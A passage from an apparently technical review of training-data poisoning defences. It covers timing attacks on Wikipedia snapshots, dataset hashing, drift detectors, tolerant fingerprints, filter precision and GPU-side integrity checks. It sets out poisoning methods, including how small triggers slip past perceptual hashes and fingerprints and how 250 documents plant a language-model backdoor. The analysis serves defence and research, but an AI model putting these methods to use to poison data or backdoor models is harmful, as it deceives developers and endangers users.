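where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. Wikipedia did not publish tᵢ,prev, but its edit history shows which edits were included, and Carlini and colleagues could work out the time from that. Their predictions were mostly within half an hour of their best estimate of the true time. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, they assumed that an attacker could get within an hour on average. About 32% of reversions took longer than that.

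Editing too early gives other editors time to undo the change, while editing too late misses the snapshot. The team estimated the share of malicious edits that would survive if the attacker shifted every edit by a from the predicted time:

A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − pᵢ(a)) · bᵢ(a).

Here pᵢ(a) is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and bᵢ(a) is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 otherwise. At the best value of a, the result was 6.5% of articles, which the NSA guidance also gives. For 35 other languages, the result ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

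The 6.5% figure is best read as the chance that a well-timed edit to an average article gets through. Nobody could realistically poison that much of Wikipedia, because its administrators would block an account or internet address that made so many edits. The team chose the best value of a with hindsight, which raises the figure, but it also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article and made cautious assumptions about timing, which lower it. An attacker interested in a few particular articles could keep trying.

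If such an edit is in the snapshot, the snapshot still matches its published hash, even if an editor removed the text from the live article ten minutes later.

The defence is to give editors more time, and Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways of doing so. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying lasted 24 hours, the share of protected articles would be about

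1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%.

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day before publishing it and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that survive by a factor of five. Accepting reversions only from trusted editors prevents an attacker from using the waiting period to delete accurate text. The extra day matters little for most training purposes. Neither method works well for rarely visited articles, or against subtle changes that look correct to a reader.

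### What the curators did

Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes of the images, and hardly anyone used them. For each dataset, the study found that only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes. LAION-5B also came with hashes, but they covered the text of the URL and caption, which an attacker who buys a domain does not change.

Carlini and colleagues warned the curators of all ten datasets. Six then added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Three large datasets released after the study's first version, including OBELISC and the image list of Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

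The original LAION-400M files were gone, so its hashes were presumably computed from a later download. Any picture that an attacker had replaced before then would also match its hash.

Reviewers for the conference that published the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and therefore reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that practically every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They wrote that curators might not insist on them because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one", and that LAION-400M's curators made the hashes optional for this reason. A user who enforced the hashes on CC3M in 2023 would have kept only a third of the dataset.

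The reply is convincing about the danger, but it also shows that adding hashes to old lists is only a partial solution. The check rejects few pictures soon after the curator computes the hashes, but it rejects more as the pictures change. Curators would have to keep revisiting the addresses, reviewing what had changed, and publishing new hashes.

Carlini and colleagues propose a public log for this kind of list, modelled on the log of website certificates. Each entry would contain a picture's address, caption and hash. Everyone could then check that they had the same list, so a dishonest or hacked curator could not give one victim a different version. Outsiders could also use the log to find expired domains and wrong captions. The team expected that several curators would eventually update such datasets continuously, and they could record each new hash in the log.

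### Crawls that have no trusted original

Common Crawl stores the pages it visits, so it could publish hashes of its files for users to check their downloads against. But those hashes would not help against poisoning, because nobody approved the pages before Common Crawl stored them.

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for agreement between websites instead. For example, a developer might use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would probably work for well-known facts, but new information starts out on only a few sites, so a strict rule would delay the material that developers refresh their data to get.

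### Newer measurements of image lists

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that image lists keep losing entries, but they mostly count failed downloads and don't compare hashes. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By April 2026 they had tried 372 million addresses from DataComp, another list of captioned web pictures, and received a file from 76.1% of them. The server refused access in 6.5% of cases, the file no longer existed in 6.4%, and the domain name could not be found in 2.9%, or about 11 million.

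The 76.1% looks worse than the 88% for CC3M, which was also an older dataset when the team checked it, but a refusal often means that a website blocks automated downloads, not that the picture is gone. The missing domains are more serious, since strangers may be able to register some of them. Oh and colleagues did not check how many were for sale, and a single failed lookup is weaker evidence of expiry than the four that Carlini and colleagues required.

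The lost pictures differ slightly from those that remain. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared DataComp URLs that failed with ones that worked. The pictures at the failed URLs were slightly larger, contained more faces, and scored slightly higher on DataComp's own measure of quality. Losing them changes the dataset's overall makeup even if every remaining picture passes a hash check.

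Many users check only that they received something. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 examples from a LAION list and first checked whether each file was available, which doesn't show whether it is still the same picture. *Theia* (2026) describes a more careful downloader for Incidents1M, a list of disaster photographs. It rejects incomplete files and error pages served as images, and replaces each failed address with another from the remaining 1.7 million until it has 100,000 pictures. This guarantees that the files are complete, but not that they show what the annotators labelled. Two teams that use the method a year apart will also get different datasets under the same name.

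Curators change the lists as well. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B without known links to suspected child abuse images. According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links and left 5.5 billion image-text pairs. People with an older copy can compare it with the new metadata and delete the same entries, but a hash check alone would not prompt them to do so.

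### A hash test on archived text

The most informative recent test, *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), concerns text. It processed 26 crawls of German university websites, made between 2012 and 2025, into 122 million documents. The public release contains only the addresses and metadata, because it is unclear whether European law allows the text to be redistributed. Each document's identifier is a shortened SHA-256 hash of its extracted text, so users can check whether they have recovered the same document.

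In August 2026 the team tried to recover 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDF files. Half of each sample came from the top tenth of a quality ranking, so the figures below are weighted to represent the whole collection.

| Share of all records | Web pages | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Text extracted | 29% | 40% |
| Text at least 80% similar to the archived text | 9% | 25% |
| Exactly the same text | 5% | 8% |

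Measured by the similarity of their five-word sequences, most of the web pages that still existed had changed considerably, so exact hashing was not the only obstacle to recovering them.

The PDF files often failed the text check even when nobody had changed them. Of those that the team could download, 56% were bit-for-bit identical to the archived file, but only 36% of these identical files produced the archived text. The team had extracted the text from images of the pages with a neural network that does not always give the same output. A curator who publishes a hash of the original PDF as well as one of the text would avoid most of these false alarms, because users could tell whether the file or the extraction had changed.

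The team could still download 75% of the web pages and 83% of the PDF files from the June 2025 crawl, but only 19% and 18% of those from February 2013. Losing a quarter of the pages in 14 months is faster than the long-term average, so the assumption above that CC3M decays at a steady rate is probably too simple. Some downloads failed not because the link was dead but because the site has since banned automated visitors, whose rules the download tool obeys.

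### How Wikipedia's snapshots have changed

Wikipedia's snapshot schedule has changed since Carlini and colleagues studied it. In January 2026, Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, stopped publishing mid-month snapshots, leaving only the monthly ones (Wikimedia, 2026). An attacker now has half as many opportunities, but each snapshot, including any vandalism in it, stays the latest for twice as long.

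Wikimedia also introduced a new export system. Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records the switch from MD5 and SHA-1 to SHA-256 for hashing the new files. The older functions are vulnerable to collisions, although this would have been very difficult to exploit in a compressed file full of other people's edits.

The effect on the timing attack is less clear. According to Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the new system starts on the 1st of the month and reads from a stored table of page versions. Wikimedia updates its table of current versions daily, so an attacker would have to predict when an edit enters the table rather than when a program reaches the article. That could be harder, or easier if the update happens at the same hour every day. The descriptions of the new system mention neither a random order nor a waiting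 period. Wikimedia is also keeping the old system's file of current articles, and the original prediction method may still work on that file.

Developers who want fresher text can do without snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service, streams every change live, so users can keep a copy of Wikipedia up to date without rebuilding it. The stream includes vandalism as soon as it happens, followed by the edits that revert it. Waiting a day before adding each change to the training data would protect a user about as well as a delayed snapshot. But users who start their copies at different times or wait for different periods will have different text, so they can't all check it against one published hash.

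## Experiments on telling natural drift from poisoning

A hash shows that a file has changed but not why. To tell a natural change from a malicious one, a developer has to examine the data or the behaviour of the model trained on it. In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand suggested as a rule of thumb that a slow change in the data or the model's performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to be an attack.

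### The gradual-or-abrupt rule

The agencies base the rule on how each kind of change usually unfolds. Drift tends to begin with small losses of accuracy, which grow if nobody updates the model. Attackers often want a large effect quickly, so they cause a sudden jump in the inputs or outputs. The agencies call each explanation only "more likely". Applying the rule takes almost no extra work, because operators should already be monitoring these figures.

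But natural changes are often abrupt. The guidance's own examples of drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how employees use data. The German rule on objections to eviction notices changed overnight. Hostile changes can also be gradual. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes fraudsters who adapt their methods over months, and *Trident* (2026) describes malware developers who upload early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them. These people are evading a model, not poisoning its training data, but the operator sees the same slow decline that would count as drift under the rule.

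A poisoner who knows the rule can also try to exploit it by adding a few records at every refresh. Whether this works depends on what the monitoring can detect.

### How drift detectors work

One common detector is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of the same measurement, such as the amounts of card payments in January and February. Let F₁(x) be the share of January payments of at most x, and F₂(x) the same share for February. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

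D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

With n payments in January and m in February, it raises an alarm if

D > √(−½ · ln(α/2)) · √((n + m) / (n·m)),

where α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For α = 0.001, the first factor is 1.95.

Suppose 40% of January payments were for 20 euros or less, compared with 34% in February, and no other amount gives a larger gap. Then D is 0.06. With 1,000 payments in each month, the threshold is 0.087, so there is no alarm. With 10,000 in each month, the threshold falls to 0.028, so the same gap raises an alarm.

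In large datasets the test therefore flags differences too small to matter. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) applied it to 590,000 card transactions, comparing the earlier half with the later half. The test flagged 190 of 428 measurements at the 0.001 level, but the fraud model did not consistently get worse. With that many transactions, a gap of half a percentage point is enough to be flagged.

The test needs a sample of the old data but no labels. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that concept drift may leave the inputs looking exactly as before, so a test without labels can miss it. For example, a change in whether the law accepts a tenant's email can change the correct label without changing the email's text.

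Other detectors monitor the model's errors. ADWIN, for example, keeps a window of recent predictions, each marked right or wrong, and compares the older part with the newer. If the error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it signals drift. This can catch concept drift, but it requires the correct answers promptly, and in fraud detection they often arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that poisoned records can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices them, and that the labels that should reveal the damage may also be corrupt.

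Dasari also tested ADWIN on simulated streams of 10,000 records, in which the correct answers changed either at once or gradually over 1,000 records. ADWIN reacted to the abrupt change but not to the gradual one. When Dasari tried to calibrate it on the card transactions, in 51 of 54 configurations it used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the drift began. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reports that a different system took only about a quarter longer to detect a slow change than a sudden one. Missing gradual change is therefore a weakness of particular detectors and settings, but an operator who relies on one of them will mostly see abrupt changes, whatever their cause.

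### Drift detectors under attack

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms indicate poisoning. They used IoTID20, a dataset of network traffic from household and other connected devices, and five classifiers that learn from records one at a time. They flipped labels in the training data or added noise to it, then ran several drift detectors on the classifiers' output. The table shows the number of alarms from the most sensitive detector, EDDM, for classifiers with no defence against poisoning.

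| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |

An operator could not tell from 13 alarms whether the labels were clean. The number of alarms also depends heavily on chance. Streaming Random Patches produced 2 alarms in one run on clean data and 13 in another, which was part of the noise experiments. Poisoning may have had little room to lower the scores of the two Hoeffding trees, because up to the 40% level they scored the same as a model that gives every record the most common label.

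Nwokoye and colleagues also looked for alarms that coincided with a poisoned record. They found none in the label-flipping experiments and one in each of a few noise experiments. These results are hard to interpret because when every training label is wrong, any alarm on the training stream must coincide with a poisoned record, so they apparently compared positions in two different streams. The study used one dataset and no repeated runs, so it is weak evidence about how often alarms and attacks coincide, but it supports their modest conclusion that a drift alarm does not prove poisoning.

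*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who try to fool a malware classifier and a drift detector at once. One of the detectors, CADE, groups harmless and malicious programs into separate clusters and flags programs far from both. Each month, an analyst inspects the 500 most unusual programs out of about 4,100 in one dataset and 6,200 in the other.

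The attacker uploads harmless programs containing a hidden pattern. The programs are labeled correctly, but a classifier trained on them learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a program is harmless. On the Windows data, 100 such programs were enough to make the retrained classifier accept all malware carrying the pattern.

Evading CADE as well was harder, and adding more poison sometimes made it even harder. In one configuration, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance between the attacker's malware and the harmless cluster. In others, the distance barely changed or fell. This gives some support to the agencies' rule, since a heavy attack can be easier to notice than a light one, but the rule does not protect against light attacks.

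The experiment also exposes a danger in the common practice of refreshing malware detectors by labeling the most unusual new programs and adding them to the training set. An attacker can get poisoned programs selected by making them look unusual. Yang and colleagues probably overstate the effect, because they assumed for simplicity that every program added at the refresh was poisoned.

### An early attempt to separate the two

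*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of attack on models that learn from a stream. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted records, which disturb the model's response to real drift. In a concept-based attack, the corrupted records form a consistent pattern that looks like real drift. These records can trigger a drift alarm and make the model adapt to the attacker's pattern, or they can contradict real drift while the model is learning it.

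Their proposed detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that compresses records and tries to reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction means that a record differs from what the network has learned. The detector works in three steps:

1. It averages the reconstruction error over a batch of 25 to 100 records.
2. It fits a trend to the errors of recent batches.
3. It tests whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one, and signals drift if it doesn't.

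To resist poisoning, the network limits the influence of extreme records on its training and uses a noise model to ignore inputs that seem corrupted. The noise model helped more against concept-based attacks, and the limit on extreme records helped more against instance-based ones.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams of one to ten million records each. They poisoned the streams by either flipping 5–25% of the labels at random or inserting 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. The scores measure how well a classifier relying on each detector performed on the poisoned streams.

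| Attack | New detector | Existing detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| False patterns | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.74 |

The paper defines the score as the share of performance lost but treats higher values as better, so the figures presumably show the share retained. If so, the new detector performed best on every stream. The false patterns did more damage than the flipped labels, even though 100 false patterns contain only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of any stream. Records that agree with one another should mislead a model more than random errors do, but the effect is surprisingly large.

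The method assumes that real drift grows and persists, while poison is a small and occasional part of the stream, so it separates changes by their size and persistence, not by who caused them. An attacker who keeps up a false pattern long enough would probably pass as drift. A real change that affects few records, such as an amendment to one section of a statute, might look like poison.

A simpler defence against false drift alarms is to retrain on a regular schedule rather than in response to alarms. In Dasari's tests on models that stayed fixed between retrainings, scheduled retraining worked better than alarm-triggered retraining for both abrupt and gradual drift, but worse when old patterns kept returning. The schedule should be kept secret, or attackers can time their poisoning around it, as they can with Wikipedia's snapshots.

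### Making a model forget

Poison in a refresh can also damage what a model learned from earlier data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a series of tasks without keeping old examples, and concludes that most standard defences are unsuitable for such models. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on these models were all designed to make them forget, and studies poison aimed at future rounds of training instead. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses attackers who poison many tasks or only a few, and either shift the average of the data or increase its spread. A monitor that tracks only averages would miss the increased spread.

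Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, showed how to cause forgetting without touching old data or changing any label. A crude attacker would put old pictures with wrong labels into the new batch. PACOL instead makes small changes δ to the new pictures x and keeps their correct labels y. It chooses the changes so that

∇L(x + δ, y) ≈ ∇L(x_old, y_wrong).

Here L is the model's error and ∇L is its gradient, which determines how a training step adjusts the model. If the two gradients match, training on the altered new pictures has almost the same effect as training on mislabelled old ones. The calculation depends on the model's current parameters, so the attacker needs either those parameters or a good imitation of the model.

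Liu and Ditzler tested the PACOL attack on standard datasets of digits and small photographs, against several methods designed to prevent forgetting. They report that a small share of poisoned samples, such as 1%, can make a model forget a chosen task while its performance on others seems unaffected. They also report that filters had more trouble finding PACOL's samples than those of other attacks.

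A curator who compared the old records with their signed hashes would find nothing wrong, because nobody had changed the records. The damage would also look like the ordinary forgetting in the TiC-LM experiments. Testing each old subject separately after an update would reveal the loss, but not whether poisoning caused it.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

The clearest evidence against relying on abrupt change as a sign of poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered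 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until it sees the trigger and then produces gibberish. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of 50 as a clear effect. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

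Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Here the number of documents mattered far more than the percentage. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

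The largest model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, spread evenly through training, so the data never changed abruptly. Monitoring ordinary accuracy would not reveal the backdoor either, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows why overall statistics hardly move. Suppose that a curator compares two versions of a dataset with N documents each, and that an attacker has replaced k documents in the newer one. However strange these documents are, they can change the share below any value by at most k/N. At α = 0.001 the threshold is 1.95 · √(2/N), so to reach it by themselves the poisoned documents must number about

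k = 2.76 · √N.

| Documents in each version | Poisoned documents needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 8,200 | 250 |
| 1 million | 2,760 |
| 260 million | 44,500 |

The last row roughly matches the largest model's training data, if documents average 1,000 tokens. As the dataset grows, the attacker still needs about 250 poisoned documents, but the minimum number that the test can detect keeps rising. Natural drift between the two versions would make the poison even harder to detect.

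The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading models. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, but the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. A filter that checked documents one by one would easily catch the poisoned ones, because they contain hundreds of random tokens. Anthropic points out in its account of the study that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into a training set than by the number they could write.

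Later results are mixed on whether the effects of poisoning survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that remained after three further stages of clean training, but it poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, more than 600 times the share in Souly's largest model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tried to make models favour one answer over another without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. A backdoor may last longer because clean training examples never contain the trigger and so do little to remove it.

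### Fingerprints that forgive small changes

Since exact hashes reject so many harmless changes, a curator might use a tolerant fingerprint, which stays similar when the data changes a little. For pictures, this is a perceptual hash. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey cells, nine across and eight down, and records whether each cell is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 bits. Resizing or re-encoding the picture usually changes only a few of these bits, so a user might accept any download whose hash differs from the original's by at most ten bits.

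But an attacker's changes can be just as small. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, each cell of the grid covers about 25 by 28 pixels. A ten-by-ten-pixel backdoor trigger inside one cell can affect only the comparisons with the cells to its left and right, so it changes at most two of the 64 bits and the picture passes. Harmlessly cropping the same picture could change dozens of bits and make it fail. The almost invisible changes that made a model mistake planes for frogs would probably pass too. A perceptual hash also can't detect changed labels, because it is computed only from the picture.

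For text and whole datasets, the usual tool is MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two sets is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1. A MinHash fingerprint applies many different hash functions to every item in a set and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, every item in the two sets combined is equally likely to give the smallest result. The two sets have the same minimum only if that item is in both, which has probability J. The fraction of minima that match therefore estimates J.

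For a document, the items might be its five-word sequences. A page of 1,000 different words has 996 of them. If someone changes one word in the middle, such as a dose from "5" to "50" milligrams, five sequences disappear and five new ones replace them. The similarity is 991/1,001, or about 0.99. An editor's correction from "50" to "5" would give the same similarity.

Datasig, a tool that the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025, uses MinHash to fingerprint whole datasets. The fingerprints let people compare two large datasets without exchanging the data, and they should expose a wholesale substitution. They are much less suited to detecting a small attack. If an attacker replaces 250 records in a dataset of a million, the Jaccard similarity J between the old and new versions is 0.9995, and a fingerprint of 400 minima has an 82% chance of staying exactly the same.

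After a legitimate refresh that replaces 2% of the records, about 384 of the minima should match, give or take four. Another 250 malicious replacements would lower the expected number by only 0.2. At most 400 of the million records determine the fingerprint, so an attacker who has the data and knows the hash functions can find those records and leave them alone.

A stricter tolerance would reject more attacks but also more legitimate updates. A curator could still use tolerant fingerprints to find the pictures that have changed completely and review those first, as long as nobody treats the others as safe.

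### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take the 1.8 million pictures in Conceptual Captions whose files had changed by 2023, and suppose that 290 of them are poisoned. That is 0.01% of the 2.9 million still online, a share that an attacker could have controlled cheaply. A hash check flags all 1.8 million, so an alarm is right

290 / 1,800,000 ≈ 0.016%

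of the time.

Now add a filter that catches 99% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It finds 287 of the 290, along with 17,997 harmless pictures. The share of its alarms that are right is

287 / (287 + 17,997) ≈ 1.6%.

For half of the alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless picture in 6,300.

Real filters vary widely. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter that caught 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The table applies these averages to the same pictures, assuming a reviewer spends ten seconds on each alarm.

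| Check | Poisoned pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Alarms that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | 290 | 1,799,710 | 0.016% | 5,000 hours |
| Filter with 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 287 | 17,997 | 1.6% | 51 hours |
| Filter with TraceGuard's averages | 285 | 97,184 | 0.3% | 271 hours |

The three other filters in that comparison caught between 7% and 47% of the poison on average. Filters for text have done worse in some tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations found none of the poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text a small language model predicts poorly. With false alarms below 5%, it caught between 0% and 2.8% of the poison, because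 the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Flagging unusually predictable text would have worked far better on two of the three datasets, but a defender would have to know beforehand that the poison was more predictable.

According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filters must catch nearly all poison because an attack needs so little. But the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, which helps the defender. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit about 25,000. This holds only if the filter misses poison at random. An attacker who can test documents against the filter will submit only the ones that pass.

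Although only 1.6% of the flagged pictures in this example are poisoned, the filter still makes human review more practical. It cuts 5,000 hours of work to 51, which one person could do in less than two weeks. But the reviewer would see about 63 harmless pictures for every poisoned one, and could easily get used to approving everything. Some poisoned pictures would also look normal even on careful inspection. A reviewer with time for only 500 alarms, the number in the malware experiments, would see about eight of the 287 poisoned pictures.

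Evidence from outside the picture, such as whether its domain has changed owners, can help here. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 61% of the remaining alarms would be right, and fewer than 500 pictures would need review. Two filters that look for similar oddities in the same pictures would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

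The curator could also skip the review and discard everything the filter flags. This would lose only about 1% of the changed pictures, which matters little if the false alarms are spread evenly. In a field that drifts, however, they probably fall more often on new kinds of record, which look unusual to a filter built on old data. Discarding those records would remove some of the material the refresh was meant to add, so reviewers should give priority to flagged records on subjects known to have changed.

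## Tests of signing systems at scale and of proofs that a model used the signed data

After a curator signs a refresh, everyone who trains on it has to hash the data again to check the signature. This could take too long for very large datasets. Even a quick check covers only the data on disk, so a developer could sign one dataset and train the model on another.

### Hashing data as it loads

*Sentry*, which Gan and Ghodsi presented in October 2025, does its hashing on the graphics processors that train the model, as each batch of records reaches their memory. For models, it can build a Merkle tree, with each thread hashing a different 8-kilobyte block. Training programs shuffle their data, so for datasets it uses LtHash (lattice hashing), whose total doesn't depend on the order of the records. If a dataset combines records from several curators, Sentry keeps a running total for each curator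 and checks it against that curator's signature.

Gan and Ghodsi compared this with hashing on an ordinary processor, using Sigstore's method. The shares in the table are for batches of 32 records.

| | CIFAR-10 | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 50,000 small pictures | 40,000 short texts |
| Largest speed-up of the whole data pipeline | 27 times | 10 times |
| Share of pipeline time spent on the check, ordinary processor | 41% | 76% |
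| Share of pipeline time spent on the check, *Sentry* | 13% | 5% |

The advertised speed-up of up to 180 times applies only to the most time-critical part of the dataset check. Some of the gain for the whole pipeline came from moving other work, such as resizing and rotating images, to the graphics processor. The check's share of the total running time is therefore a more informative measure, and it became small. Raising the number of curators from 1 to 128 made the check only 15% slower.

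Both datasets are tiny. The pictures in CIFAR-10 take up about 154 megabytes, roughly a 70,000th of the 11-terabyte dataset in the earlier example. The tests on models better indicate speed at scale. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL, an older language model. At that rate, hashing 11 terabytes would take about nine hours, which is short compared with a training run of several weeks. *Sentry* hashed the model up to 269 times as fast, which would cut the nine hours to about two minutes, far less than it takes to read the data from storage. The speedup was much smaller with SHA-256, at most 30 times in the main tests, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it.

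Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, but the design has weaknesses as a defence against tampering. The hash of a picture covers its pixels but apparently not its label, so Dahme's attack on 48 labels would go undetected. The system also compares the total with the signature only after the last batch, when the model has already learned from any altered records. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so the alarm could come at the end of training. The total matches only if the program reads every record exactly once, which rarely happens when developers mix a sample of old data into an update.

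The total is also much shorter than Facebook's, with 32 numbers instead of 1,024. By a standard estimate for attacks on sums of hashes, someone who replaced 32,768 of the CIFAR-10 pictures with carefully chosen variants could match the signed total after about 2^47 hash computations. That is feasible, unlike the 2^128 needed to find a SHA-256 collision. A longer total would make this attack infeasible but would be somewhat slower.

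*Sentry* runs only on NVIDIA graphics processors. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes similar checks for Intel graphics processors, but they cover models rather than datasets.

### Finding the altered cell

When a check fails, the user needs to know how much of the data has changed. Ali and Cassioli describe a company that finds the mismatch only after training a model on a partner's table. If two labels changed, a small retraining may be enough, but thousands of changed labels would call for a full investigation.

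Their cell-by-cell tree is meant to settle this. In tests on 50-row tables, they altered one random cell at a time and compared the new tree with the original. The plain tree used as the baseline has one hash per row.

| Columns | Build time, cell by cell | Build time, plain tree | Ratio | Altered cells located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.8 ms | 5.3 ms | 4.1 | 8 of 8 |
| 10 | 66.4 ms | 6.7 ms | 10.0 | 8 of 8 |
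| 30 | 194.8 ms | 6.6 ms | 29.7 | 8 of 8 |

The perfect score follows from the design. If row 3 of the column "amount" contains 42, the program hashes the text "col:amount:3:42". Changing 42 to 43 changes that hash and no other cell's, so comparing the two trees must find exactly this cell unless SHA-256 has a collision or the program has a bug. Ali and Cassioli write that they expected 100% by construction. The trials tested the program and could not have shown the idea to be wrong.

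No file in the tests was larger than 2 megabytes, so the behaviour at scale is untested. A table with 10 columns and 800 rows took one second, and the time grew in proportion to the number of rows. At that rate, a million rows would take about 21 minutes and a billion about two weeks. The program is written in JavaScript, and a faster one should cut these times a great deal. The tree for a billion rows and ten columns would still take up about 640 gigabytes, ten times as much as a tree with one hash per row.

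Frequent updates cause a more serious problem, because every hash contains a row number. Ali and Cassioli tried several harder edits on a table with 20 rows and 4 columns:

| Edit | Cells reported as changed |
|---|---|
| Three cells altered | Those three |
| One row inserted | 12 to 16 of the 20 rows, depending on the column |
| One row deleted | 11 to 15 of the 20 rows, depending on the column |
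| One column renamed | All 20 rows of that column |

Inserting or deleting a row renumbers every row after it. If a curator removed one person's record near the top of a large table, an intruder's changes further down would be lost among the false reports. Replacing values in place doesn't cause this. Ali and Cassioli suggest matching rows by content in a future version. It would be simpler to hash a permanent identifier instead of the row number, as Dahme's formula does, so that a deletion leaves the other hashes unchanged.

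### Training on something else

A developer can pass all of these checks and still train on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a simple way to do this, in which the developer trains first on a privately collected dataset and then on the trust's data. The checks pass because the signature on the trust's data is valid and the model did learn from that data.

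An auditor may therefore want evidence that the model learned from certain records and that it learned from nothing else. The second claim matters more for poisoning, because a developer or an intruder could add a few hundred poisoned documents after the signature check.

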